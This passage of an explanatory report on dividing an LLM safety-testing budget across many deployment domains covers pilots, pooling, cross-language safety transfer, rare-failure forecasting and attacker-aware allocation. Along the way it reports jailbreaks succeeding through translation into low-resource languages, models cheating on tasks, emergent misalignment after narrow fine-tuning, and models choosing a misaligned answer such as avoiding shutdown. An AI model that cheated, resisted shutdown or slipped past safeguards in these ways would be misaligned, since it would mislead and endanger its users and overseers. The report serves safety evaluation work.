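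| Labels | Equal allocation | Two steps with a pilot | Morikawa and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.73 | 1.08 |

The value below 1 presumably reflects chance variation between simulation runs. The two-step method falls further behind as the budget grows because it gives no extra labels to the groups it has ruled out. In an artificial example with error rates from 2% to 35%, its squared error was up to 38 times the ideal. Equal allocation's squared error never exceeded 1.5 times the ideal in either test. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a similar 2024 result by Cai and Rafi, which found that the estimated version of Neyman's rule can be less efficient than a balanced division after a small pilot.

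Larger pilots help, but they must be very large when failures are rare. In simulations with continuous scores, Morikawa and colleagues largely removed the problem for a related method by raising the pilot from two observations per group to five. But with a failure rate of 1%, five pilot tests would find no failures 95% of the time.

The simplest fix is to guarantee every domain some tests in the second step, whatever the pilot found. Liu and colleagues require at least one test per group, and Shen and colleagues let the user set the minimum. One test is enough to produce an estimate, but not enough to solve the problem for a domain like Z.

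Another fix is to keep the estimated spread above zero. The developer can add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each domain's results, so that 20 clean tests count as 1 failure in 22, or 4.5%. If all three pilots are clean, the estimated spreads are equal, and the developer divides the remaining tests in proportion to traffic times severity. The estimated failure rate falls gradually as clean results accumulate, reaching 0.1% after 1,000 clean tests.

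Lee and colleagues calculate a fixed amount from the size of the pilot and the number of items, then add it to every estimated spread. With 50 pilot tests in each of 2,000 domains and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 0.70. That is more than the largest spread a yes-or-no test can have, so the pilot would have little influence on how the budget is divided. Liu and colleagues chose a similar amount, 0.75, by experiment. When 0.75 is added, the most uncertain group can get at most 1.67 times as many tests per question as the most certain one.

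Morikawa and colleagues' own method handles the uncertainty by randomly drawing a spread for every domain before each new test, from the range that fits the results so far. It then picks the domain where a test would help most if those draws were true. A domain with few tests has a wide range, so the value drawn for it is sometimes high, and it gets another test. The squared error stayed within about 8% of the ideal on the comments and 15% on the artificial example. Both had only five groups, and failures were far more common than one in a thousand.

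A developer can also replace the pilot with other evidence, such as results from the previous release or an AI judge's scores. This saves tests but can reproduce the original problem. If the judge doesn't detect wrong doses, veterinary dosing will appear to have no failures and no spread, however many conversations it scores. Traffic times severity is a safer starting point because it doesn't depend on having seen a failure. However, it treats traffic as fixed, and an attacker can choose a domain that ordinary users rarely visit.

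## When test results in one domain say something about another

Under both Neyman's rule and a guaranteed minimum, a test of veterinary dosing counts as evidence about veterinary dosing alone, but some failures have the same cause in many domains. If the model stops being cautious whenever a user claims to be a professional, people posing as vets, pharmacists or lawyers can all exploit this, and a tester can discover it in any of those domains. However, only tests of tenancy letters will reveal that the model relies on a repealed rent law.

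The choice between a shared budget and separate minimums depends largely on whether failures more often have causes shared across domains or causes specific to one domain. If the model failed at the same rate everywhere and for the same reasons, about 3,000 tests without a failure, in any mix of domains, would rule out a failure rate above 0.1% in all of them. If every domain had its own causes of failure, each rare domain would need about 3,000 tests of its own, which gives the 6 million conversations calculated earlier.

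### Partial pooling

Statisticians deal with cases between these extremes by partial pooling. They estimate each domain's failure rate from its own results and from the average of all domains, and give its own results more weight as tests accumulate. This takes a hierarchical model, which treats the failure rates of the domains as draws from one common distribution. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies one such model, the beta-binomial, to sets of questions with right and wrong answers. In its simplest form,

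estimated failure rate = (*k* × *m* + failures) / (*k* + *n*),

where *n* is the number of tests in the domain, *m* is the average failure rate across domains, and *k* is the number of tests that the average counts for. If the average is 1% and counts for 100 tests, the developer calculates as if every domain had already failed once in 100 tests.

| Result of 50 tests | Estimate from the domain alone | Pooled estimate |
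|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0%, upper limit 5.8% | 0.7%, upper limit 2.0% |
| 1 failure | 2% | 1.3% |
| 10 failures | 20% | 7.3% |

Pooling makes clean results much more reassuring. Without it, each domain would need 149 clean tests instead of 50 to reach an upper limit of 2.0%. Over 2,000 rare domains, that adds about 198,000 conversations, almost the whole budget in the earlier example.

But pooling also makes a bad domain look much better than it is. After ten failures in 50 tests, the pooled model estimates a failure rate between about 4% and 12%, while the domain's own results give a range of 10% to 34%. If the true rate were 20%, the developer would need about 280 tests in that domain before the pooled estimate reached even 15%.

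This happens because *k* contains an assumption about how much domains differ. If σ is the standard deviation of failure rates between domains, then

*k* = *m*(1 − *m*)/σ² − 1.

Giving the average the weight of 100 tests implies that domains' failure rates typically differ from it by about one percentage point. If that were true, only about one domain in 100,000 would produce ten or more failures in 50 tests. A developer that sees such a result should first question whether the domains are really that similar.

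The developer can also build the doubt into the model. Suppose 99% of domains follow the pattern above, and the other 1% are broken, with failure rates anywhere from 0 to 100%. After ten failures in 50 tests, the probability that the domain is broken is about 97%, and its estimated failure rate rises to 21%. After 50 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 2.0%. The developer therefore keeps nearly all the benefit for clean domains without hiding the bad one. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions to evaluate a single AI system on a small number of trials.

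### Small-area estimation

Survey statisticians had the same problem with surveys that covered a whole country but reached only a few people in each district. Their solution, small-area estimation, is the forerunner of partial pooling in AI evaluation. In the standard model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979, a district's own survey result gets the weight

γ = σ² / (σ² + *d*),

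where *d* is the sampling variance of that result. The rest of the weight goes to a prediction from known facts about the district, such as incomes in tax records, and σ² is the variance between districts that those facts don't explain.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tried this on language models in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on 34 types of task, using about 27 graded answers for each, and compared the estimates with its accuracy on all 9,324 questions. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points when they used only each task's own answers. Their best method reduced it to 5.9 points, a reduction that would otherwise have required nearly twice as many graded answers.

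Pulling estimates towards a plain average hardly helped. Most of the gain came from knowing what share of earlier models had answered each question correctly, and some came from grouping related tasks. This suggests that a developer would gain little by pulling its estimate for ferret dosing towards the average of 2,000 unrelated domains. A prediction based on cat and dog dosing, or on how earlier models did on ferret dosing, would probably be more useful.

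Kawano and colleagues also estimated how satisfied users were in 63 domains, each a combination of a chatbot and a type of conversation. An AI judge's scores correlated only 0.40 with individual users' ratings but 0.93 with the domain averages. A judge that is too unreliable to grade one conversation can therefore still help compare domains. In the quarter of domains with the least precise results, the best method cut the width of the 95% ranges from 15 points to 7 on a scale of 1 to 100.

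These outcomes are far more common than safety failures. When failures are rare, the Fay–Herriot model has the same weakness as Neyman's rule after a pilot with no failures. The estimated variance is zero, so the model gives all the weight to the domain's own result. The beta-binomial model avoids this. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) also borrows information between tasks to improve precision, but its results remain valid even if the tasks have little in common.

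### A weakness in one harm area

The best evidence for failures concentrated in a few domains comes from Anthropic's tests. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful single prompts, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Anthropic traces most of that drop to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 policy areas have equal numbers of prompts, the rate of harmless responses on illegal substances must have fallen by more than 13 percentage points. In child safety, Fable 5.1 still scored 99.90%.

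The model often refused the explicit request but then gave closely related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted some answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use, so people could reasonably disagree about how serious the decline is.

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had the same weakness. It failed on more than 25% of prompts about illegal and controlled substances, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributes almost all of the drop in overall score to these prompts. Anthropic had only just added this category and would have seen almost no decline without it. On a harder set of English prompts that excluded the category, the two models scored 99.14% and 99.19%.

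The overall results for Mythos Preview were nearly the same in all seven languages, between 97.5% and 98.1%. This suggests that the weakness was limited to one harm area, drugs, but was present in every language tested. A tester could probably have found it by asking about drugs in Hindi or French.

### Transfer between languages

In other models, safety has transferred much less well between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, who translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

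The gap has narrowed since then but has not closed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with 75 prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the other languages. By the zero-failure bound, 75 clean tests rule out rates above 3.9%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the prompts were machine-translated and another model labelled the answers. One of the highest rates, 24%, comes from six unsafe answers to 25 Yoruba prompts, and no Yoruba speaker checked those answers.

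Large models can also be less safe in one major language than in another. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks on ten frontier models succeeded 34.5% of the time in English, 43.9% in German and 48.3% in Spanish. The models answered general knowledge questions almost equally well in all three, so a developer can't infer a model's safety in a language from its fluency in it. The study can't separate the effect of the language from that of the country the prompts describe.

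*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared 12 South Asian languages and found that identical prompts received the same safety judgment across languages only 12.8% of the time. If this means agreement in all 12 languages at once, it is less extreme than it sounds, because agreement would fall that low if each language independently departed from the usual judgment 16% of the time. Still, 16% is a lot for a developer that tests in Hindi and assumes the result holds in Tamil.

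The largest of these studies, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), has evidence for both sides. It covers 1.9 million graded responses from 61 configurations of models from five companies, using prompts about 18 kinds of harm in ten languages. Configurations that refused prompts about one kind of harm generally refused the others, which suggests a shared mechanism, although the evidence for this was borderline on a second set of prompts.

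Yet 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. Grok, xAI's model, gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. A check of its answers found that it had rarely just misunderstood the question. The researchers also found that some prompts were harder in one language than another, especially in physical harm categories such as theft and weapons. A developer therefore can't correct for language by adding a fixed margin to its English failure rate, because some models fail less often in other languages.

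### Agents and professions

Fable 5.1 became worse at refusing harmful single prompts, but as a coding or computer-use agent it refused malicious tasks at rates comparable to those of recent Claude models. Testing it only as an agent would therefore have missed the decline in chat.

Results can differ even within one harm area. In child safety, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single prompts but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of long conversations. Part of that difference comes from the stricter standard for conversations, which fail if they contain one bad answer. Skipping the long conversations because the single prompts had gone well would still be a mistake.

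Scores on different agent-safety tests are also only weakly correlated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models' scores on several sets of these tests and reported a median correlation of only 0.22 between sets. It found no basis for inferring a common safety factor behind the scores.

Researchers have published much less about transfer between professions. The closest result is in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which analysed eight sets of safety tests and found three separate factors behind the differences between models. It called these refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Health-ORSC, a set of health questions, belonged to the contextual harm factor, along with AdvBench, a general set of harmful prompts. But these are the only two of the eight sets that score answers by matching text, so some of their similarity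 may come from the scoring.

The truthfulness factor matters more for rare professional uses. A model that gives the wrong dose for a ferret or the wrong notice period for a tenant is making a false statement in answer to a legitimate question. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, so a good record of refusing harmful requests is poor evidence about such mistakes.

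### How far safety scores move together

In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of 134 models, one factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and all three factors together explained 77%. Scores on two general sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. Models that did well on these also tended to refuse more harmless requests. A developer that has run one of these two sets learns little by running the other, and could spend the money on a domain it hasn't tested.

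Safety benchmarks rank models less consistently when the right answer depends on circumstances. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) paired the prompts of each of five safety benchmarks with the scoring methods of all five, and tested 13 open models on the 25 combinations. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. Changing the scoring method made more difference than changing the prompts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests of the same concept ranked models consistently, but safety tests did not.

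Single safety scores mostly cover the harms that tests agree on. For example, *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) combines five evaluations of harms with no legitimate use into one index. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends on judgment or context. This is a sensible start, but most rare professional uses are closer to the omitted subjects.

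All these correlations compare models, but a developer preparing a release has one model and many domains. Even if models that do better than others on fraud usually do better on weapons too, a single model may still fail far more often on one than on the other. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published results in November 2026 that illustrate this. The first two columns give the chance that one attack succeeds, and the last gives the share of ordinary tasks in which the model cheated.

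| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, but the ratios vary widely. Neon's rate is about twice Astra's for biological weapons and ten times Astra's for cheating. To predict one column from another, a developer needs to know how earlier models did on both, but three models, two of them from one company, are too few to establish a reliable relationship.

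### When one change affects many domains

Research on emergent misalignment gives the most striking evidence that failures in different domains can share a cause. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on insecure code, and it began to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about power and society. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later work produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in three families of open models, and a very small change to a model's weights was enough to cause it.

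A fault that enters through one domain can spread to many others, and a tester might notice it first in an everyday domain. But the affected models could still refuse direct harmful requests, so a standard set of harmful prompts can miss the problem. Developers that use results from one domain to judge others therefore need to include open-ended questions in their common tests.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment after narrow training varied between test questions. They could partly predict the scores from how the model represented those questions internally before the training. This might eventually help developers decide what to test after retraining a model. So far, these experiments show that failures in different domains can have a common cause, but not what share of ordinary failures do. For example, retraining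 on bad code doesn't explain why a model treats a repealed rent law as still in force.

System prompts have broad effects too. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on claude.ai, Fable 5.1's harmless rate on single prompts rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, cutting failures by more than 90%. In long conversations, the prompt improved results in several harm areas, including biological weapons, and raised the child safety score from 84% to 100%. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 without a system prompt but better on claude.ai.

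One remedy that works across many harm areas is consistent with a common cause but doesn't prove one, because a system prompt can contain a separate instruction for each weakness. Anthropic had revised this one to fix problems its experts had found. Applications with the same prompt therefore probably share some failures. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* suggests treating different system prompts as test cases, so that a developer can estimate how much results vary between prompts without testing each one heavily.

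### Measuring transfer by leaving a domain out

A developer can measure transfer in its own model. Suppose it picks 40 rare domains at random and runs 500 test conversations in each, which uses a tenth of its budget of 200,000. It then leaves out one domain and predicts the failure rate there from the other 39 and anything else it knows, such as results from earlier models. It compares the prediction with the measured rate, and repeats this for every domain.

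Some of the error comes from chance in the 500 tests. With an average failure rate of 1%, chance alone produces a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points. The developer should subtract this part:

σ² ≈ average squared error − *m*(1 − *m*)/500.

If the typical error is 1.1 points, σ is about 1.0 point. This correction can be important. Kawano and colleagues compared ways of checking pooled estimates, and the methods without a correction overstated the error several times over.

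After the correction, σ is roughly the error the developer should expect when it predicts the failure rate of a domain it hasn't tested. If it wants a typical error no larger than *T*, it needs about

*n* = *m*(1 − *m*)(1/*T*² − 1/σ²)

tests in each domain, and none if σ is already below *T*. The table assumes an average failure rate of 1%.

| Error in predicting an untested domain (σ) | Tests needed for an error of 1 point | Tests needed for an error of 0.5 points |
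|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0 | 297 |
| 3 points | 88 | 385 |
| No useful prediction | 99 | 396 |

When test results in one domain accurately predict results in another, they can remove the need for a guaranteed minimum, but moderately accurate predictions save surprisingly few tests. Predictions that are typically wrong by 3 points replace only 11 tests per domain, so the developer still has to run nearly as many as it would with no prediction.

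The check needs many domains, and extra conversations in a few domains can't replace them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Counting all 400 runs as separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3. Similarly, 20,000 conversations in 40 domains provide only 40 observations of how domains differ.

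The developer should also leave out whole families of related domains. Predicting cat dosing from dog dosing is much easier than predicting veterinary dosing from law and accounting, and the harder test better shows how well predictions will work in domains unlike any already tested. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues left out a whole language, their model rated a randomly chosen unsafe response as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% when it had data from every language. That is good evidence that the order of risks transfers, but a developer setting a minimum also has to predict the rates of unsafe responses, which this measure doesn't test.

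Poor data can make transfer look better than it is. If the same AI grader passes every answer in fields it doesn't understand, those fields will all have a measured failure rate of zero and appear to predict each other perfectly. An expert should therefore grade a sample in each domain used for the check. The conversations should also be sampled at random from each domain. In an experiment by Kawano and colleagues, responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample, and the resulting bias persisted however large the sample was. Using conversations found through complaints would cause a similar problem.

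Even a well-run check can miss the few domains where the model fails badly. If the model fails badly in 1% of rare domains, a random sample of 40 has a 67% chance of including none of them. In that case, the developer would conclude that transfer is excellent and might set the minimum at zero. The check would need 299 domains to have a 95% chance of including at least one where the model fails badly.

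A small minimum offers protection with fewer tests. Ten tests in each of the 2,000 rare domains take 20,000 conversations, as many as the check. If the model fails a quarter of the time in a domain, as Mythos Preview did on illegal substances, ten tests have a 94% chance of showing at least one failure. A developer with good evidence of transfer can reasonably reduce its minimum from 50 tests per domain to ten, but it needs much stronger evidence to remove the minimum entirely.

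## Rare severe harm and attackers who choose the domain

A guaranteed minimum of ten tests per domain can expose a domain where the model often fails, but it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. A failure that rare hardly matters in most domains, but it matters a great deal if it could kill thousands of people or if someone is looking for it.

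### How much of the harm a few domains can hold

Statisticians often describe very unequal quantities, such as wealth, with a Pareto distribution. If expected harm follows one, the share of domains with harm above *x* is

(*x*₀/*x*)^α,

where *x*₀ is the harm in the mildest domain and α determines how quickly larger harms become rare. A domain that is a fraction *u* of the way down the ranking then has harm *x*₀ × *u*^(−1/α). Adding this up over the top fraction *q* of domains and dividing by the total gives their share of all harm:

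share = *q*^(1 − 1/α), for α above 1.

| α | Domains with ten times the harm are rarer by a factor of | Share of the top 1% (20 of 2,000 domains) | Share of the top 0.1% (2 of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.16 | 14 | 53% | 39% |

The last row matches the familiar rule that 20% of cases account for 80% of the total. One or two extreme domains could make the figures for a real list of 2,000 domains very different, and nobody has measured α for the uses of an AI model. But a mass-casualty weapon is so much worse than a badly written email that the last row may understate how concentrated the harm is.

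In that row, the 20 worst domains have on average about 110 times as much expected harm per domain as the others. Halving the failure rate in one of them prevents as much harm as removing every failure from 56 of the others. This is a strong argument for spending most of the budget on a few domains where failures could be catastrophic.

Developers' frontier safety policies, which cover the most dangerous abilities of their models, follow the same logic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself. Anthropic adds that other risks matter too, and leaves them to its usage rules and its research on social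 effects. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Developers may therefore also have legal reasons to keep focusing on catastrophic risks.

### Nobody knows for certain which domains are worst

All this assumes the developer can tell which 20 domains are the worst. Suppose it identifies 15 of them correctly and tests only those. It then learns nothing about the other five, which account for about 13% of all expected harm when α is 1.16.

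The companies' own lists of severe risks aren't settled. OpenAI counts cybersecurity among its catastrophic risks, while Anthropic reports on it outside the chapter on its scaling policy. Anthropic has published nine versions of that policy since September 2023 and expects its recommendations to change significantly as it learns more. Anthropic currently tests for automated research only in AI, partly because AI research is easier to assess than the other fields.

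Past incidents are a poor guide to the worst cases. Suppose one failure in a thousand does 10,000 points of damage and the rest do one point each, so the true average is about 11 points. A record of 100 failures has a 90% chance of including none of the severe ones, in which case the average would appear to be one point.

A guaranteed minimum number of tests does little to solve this problem, since 50 tests would rarely reveal a fault that appears once in a thousand conversations. Guaranteeing every domain a short severity assessment would be more useful. In each assessment, someone who knows the field would consider the worst harm a wrong answer could cause. Assessing 2,000 domains at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours.

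### Forecasting failures that tests haven't shown

Even in a heavily tested domain, the worst failures may be too rare to appear in tests. If one conversation in a million produces a failure, 200,000 tests have an 18% chance of showing at least one, while 100 million real conversations would produce about 100. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once many people use a model.

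More realistic tests help only up to a point. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that simulated deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 models predicted misbehaviour after release much better than the company's existing tests did. But in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that this method loses resolution once failures become rare enough.

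*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to forecast such failures from small samples. For each prompt, the researchers estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that prompt. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a probability of one in 10,000. These small probabilities are informative even when no test has failed, and the highest of them rise in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows.

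The forecast takes three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to rarer prompts than the sample contains.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For a broad class of distributions, this relationship approaches a straight line far enough out in the tail. On that line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. The table uses invented figures for a sample of 900 prompts and a factor of 0.75.

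| How rare the prompt is | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 90 (tenth highest in the sample) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 900 (highest in the sample) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 9,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 90,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

No prompt in this sample produces the unwanted answer more than once in a thousand tries, but among 90,000 prompts the developer should expect one that produces it about once in 50 tries.

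Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each substance and measured the responses of four versions of Claude. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, that figure was 72%.

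The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The appendix figures, averaged over all forecast lengths, show that larger samples gave better forecasts.

| Prompts in the sample | Typical error of the forecast |
|---|---|
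| 100 | a factor of about 105 |
| 200 | a factor of about 50 |
| 500 | a factor of about 43 |
| 1,000 | a factor of about 22 |

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so their errors were more often on the cautious side. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten highest, were too low 72% of the time.

In most of these experiments the researchers measured the probability of a single sentence, which they could calculate directly without generating answers. A real attacker could use many differently worded answers. To measure how often answers contained a key piece of information in any wording, the researchers had to generate 100 to 500 responses to each prompt. They did this for one small model, and the average error was only a factor of 1.5. That is encouraging, but 100 responses can't reveal probabilities much below 1%, so this test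 left less room for large errors.

### Using forecasts to divide the work

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to the problem of many deployment domains. They generated 100,000 system prompts that set up a model as an assistant in fields such as sales, business and medicine, with various personalities. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. From samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts, they forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer that any system prompt in a much larger set would produce. The average error was about 15% overall and about 55% on questions where no system prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

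A developer could use the method this way to estimate how bad its worst domain is without testing them all. But the forecast wouldn't identify which domain that is, and a multiple-choice answer may differ from what the model does in a long conversation.

Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to divide computing between two red-teaming models. The goal was to find the single most effective prompt, either by generating many prompts with a small model or fewer with a model that used 10 to 100 times as much computing per prompt. Across 223 combinations of computing per prompt and total budget, the forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A developer could compare domains in the same way, by testing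 a small sample in each and spending the rest of the budget where the forecast is worst, but they didn't test this.

The method requires test prompts that resemble the prompts people will use after release. It also assumes that attackers don't change their approach in response to the model. Because it fits a line to only ten points, one or two unusual prompts can shift the line. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, while a popular model receives billions a day.

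Later work reduces the number of responses needed to estimate the elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This corrects for the alteration and lets them estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but most outside testers don't.

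They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from below one in a million to 19%. So even a precise estimate for a single prompt is weak evidence about a domain.

Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of rare behaviours with as few as 200 tests and no access to the model's weights. They break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, if 10% of answers pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second, and 10% of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is one in a thousand. The method requires a behaviour that comes in degrees, and they tested it on very long and very repetitive answers. It might also work for wrong drug doses, since a dose can be wrong by a little or a lot. But they generate their prompts artificially, and they warn against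 reading the results as failure rates in real use.

### Bounding the time until an unsafe answer

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) estimate how many responses a model generates to a prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. For each prompt they calculate a lower bound on that number, meant to hold for 90% of new prompts. If each response has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the first 105 are all safe with 90% probability, so the ideal bound is 106.

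Many prompts produce no unsafe response before the budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt those researchers' methods. They train a model to predict the time to failure, then use a separate set of calibration prompts to correct its predictions.

The correction requires its own budget decision, because the method either generates responses to a calibration prompt up to the predicted time or skips the prompt. Prompts with a low chance of selection count for more when chosen. The chance of selection that best keeps these weights small is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses a prompt would need, capped at 100%. Neyman's rule also uses the square root of the resources each sample requires.

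In one test, a small Llama model generated about 30 million completions of 99,442 unfinished sentences, and a classifier marked the toxic ones. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget. However, the guarantee applies to prompts on average, not to each group. If rare domains make up 20% of traffic, the bounds could hold for every prompt in the common domains but only half of those in the rare ones and still hold for 90% overall.

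### Neither method works with 50 tests

A developer could use 50 conversations in a domain to sample one response to each of 50 prompts, but one response is too few to estimate a prompt's elicitation probability. Sampling 50 responses to a single prompt would reveal little about the rest of the domain. Even if the developer could calculate the probabilities directly, the ten highest of 50 would be the top fifth of the sample, which is too large a share to count as a tail. The smallest sample Jones and colleagues tried was 100 prompts, and at that size their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 100.

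Davidov and colleagues' formula gives a similar answer. For a 90% target and 90% confidence, the share of prompts for which the bound is sure to hold is at best

90% − √(7 × ln(10)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of calibration prompts. With 50 prompts this is 33%, which is useless for safety. Raising it to 85% takes about 6,400 prompts, and that leaves out the data needed to train the predictor.

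Both methods therefore favour concentrated testing. Running 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each takes 100,000 conversations, half the budget in the earlier example, to test for one kind of failure in one domain. That much testing may be justified for weapons but not for tenancy letters.

### Attackers who look for the weakest domain

A developer can measure how often ordinary users visit each domain, since their work determines which ones they use. But an attacker may choose the domain where the model is weakest, even if it has almost no traffic. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared how best to protect physical sites against chance events and against attackers. They found it best to concentrate resources where protection has the most effect when the risk is chance, but to spread them to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites when facing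 an attacker. Dividing resources in proportion to risk, a common practice, was not the best policy in either case.

Game theorists study the second case with Stackelberg security games. A defender commits to a way of protecting several targets with limited resources. The attacker observes this and then chooses one target. Each side's payoff depends on which target is attacked and whether the defender covers it. The defender picks the division of resources that leaves it best off after the attacker's response. The defender may also randomise, as when a patrol follows an unpredictable route. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles airport have all used such models.

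*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to assign evaluators to domains such as coding, medicine and law. The evaluators could be people or weaker AI models, with different costs and skills. The game would determine how much effort each domain gets, and the evaluators would then test that domain by red-teaming or other methods. The attacker in the model can represent either a real person who exploits lightly tested areas or uncertainty about where failures will occur.

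Kim and colleagues have not tested this proposal in an experiment. They acknowledge that the payoffs have to reflect rare severe harm instead of average error, and that attackers' goals are hard to learn from the few records of their attempts. The success of airport patrols is weak evidence that the proposal would work for language models, because the patrols cover a known list of terminals and no such list exists for a language model's uses.

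### Three targets and one unit of testing

Suppose three domains are worth 10, 5 and 1 to an attacker, and the developer loses whatever the attacker gains. Coverage is the probability that the developer finds and repairs a domain's weakness before release. One unit of testing can cover one domain completely, or several domains partly. The expected loss in a domain is

value × (1 − coverage).

The attacker chooses the domain where this is highest. The developer should therefore move testing towards that domain until it is no worse than the next one. If *a* is the coverage of the first domain and the second gets the rest, this means

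10(1 − *a*) = 5(1 − (1 − *a*)) = 5*a*,

so *a* is 67%, the second domain gets 33%, and the loss in each is 3.33. The third domain gets nothing, since an attacker could gain only 1 there even without any testing. The last column of the table gives the average loss if failures instead strike each domain equally often by chance.

| Division | Worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 1 | Loss to an attacker | Average loss by chance |
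|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against an attacker | 67% | 33% | 0% | 3.33 | 2.56 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.67 | 3.56 |
| In proportion to value | 63% | 31% | 6% | 3.75 | 2.71 |
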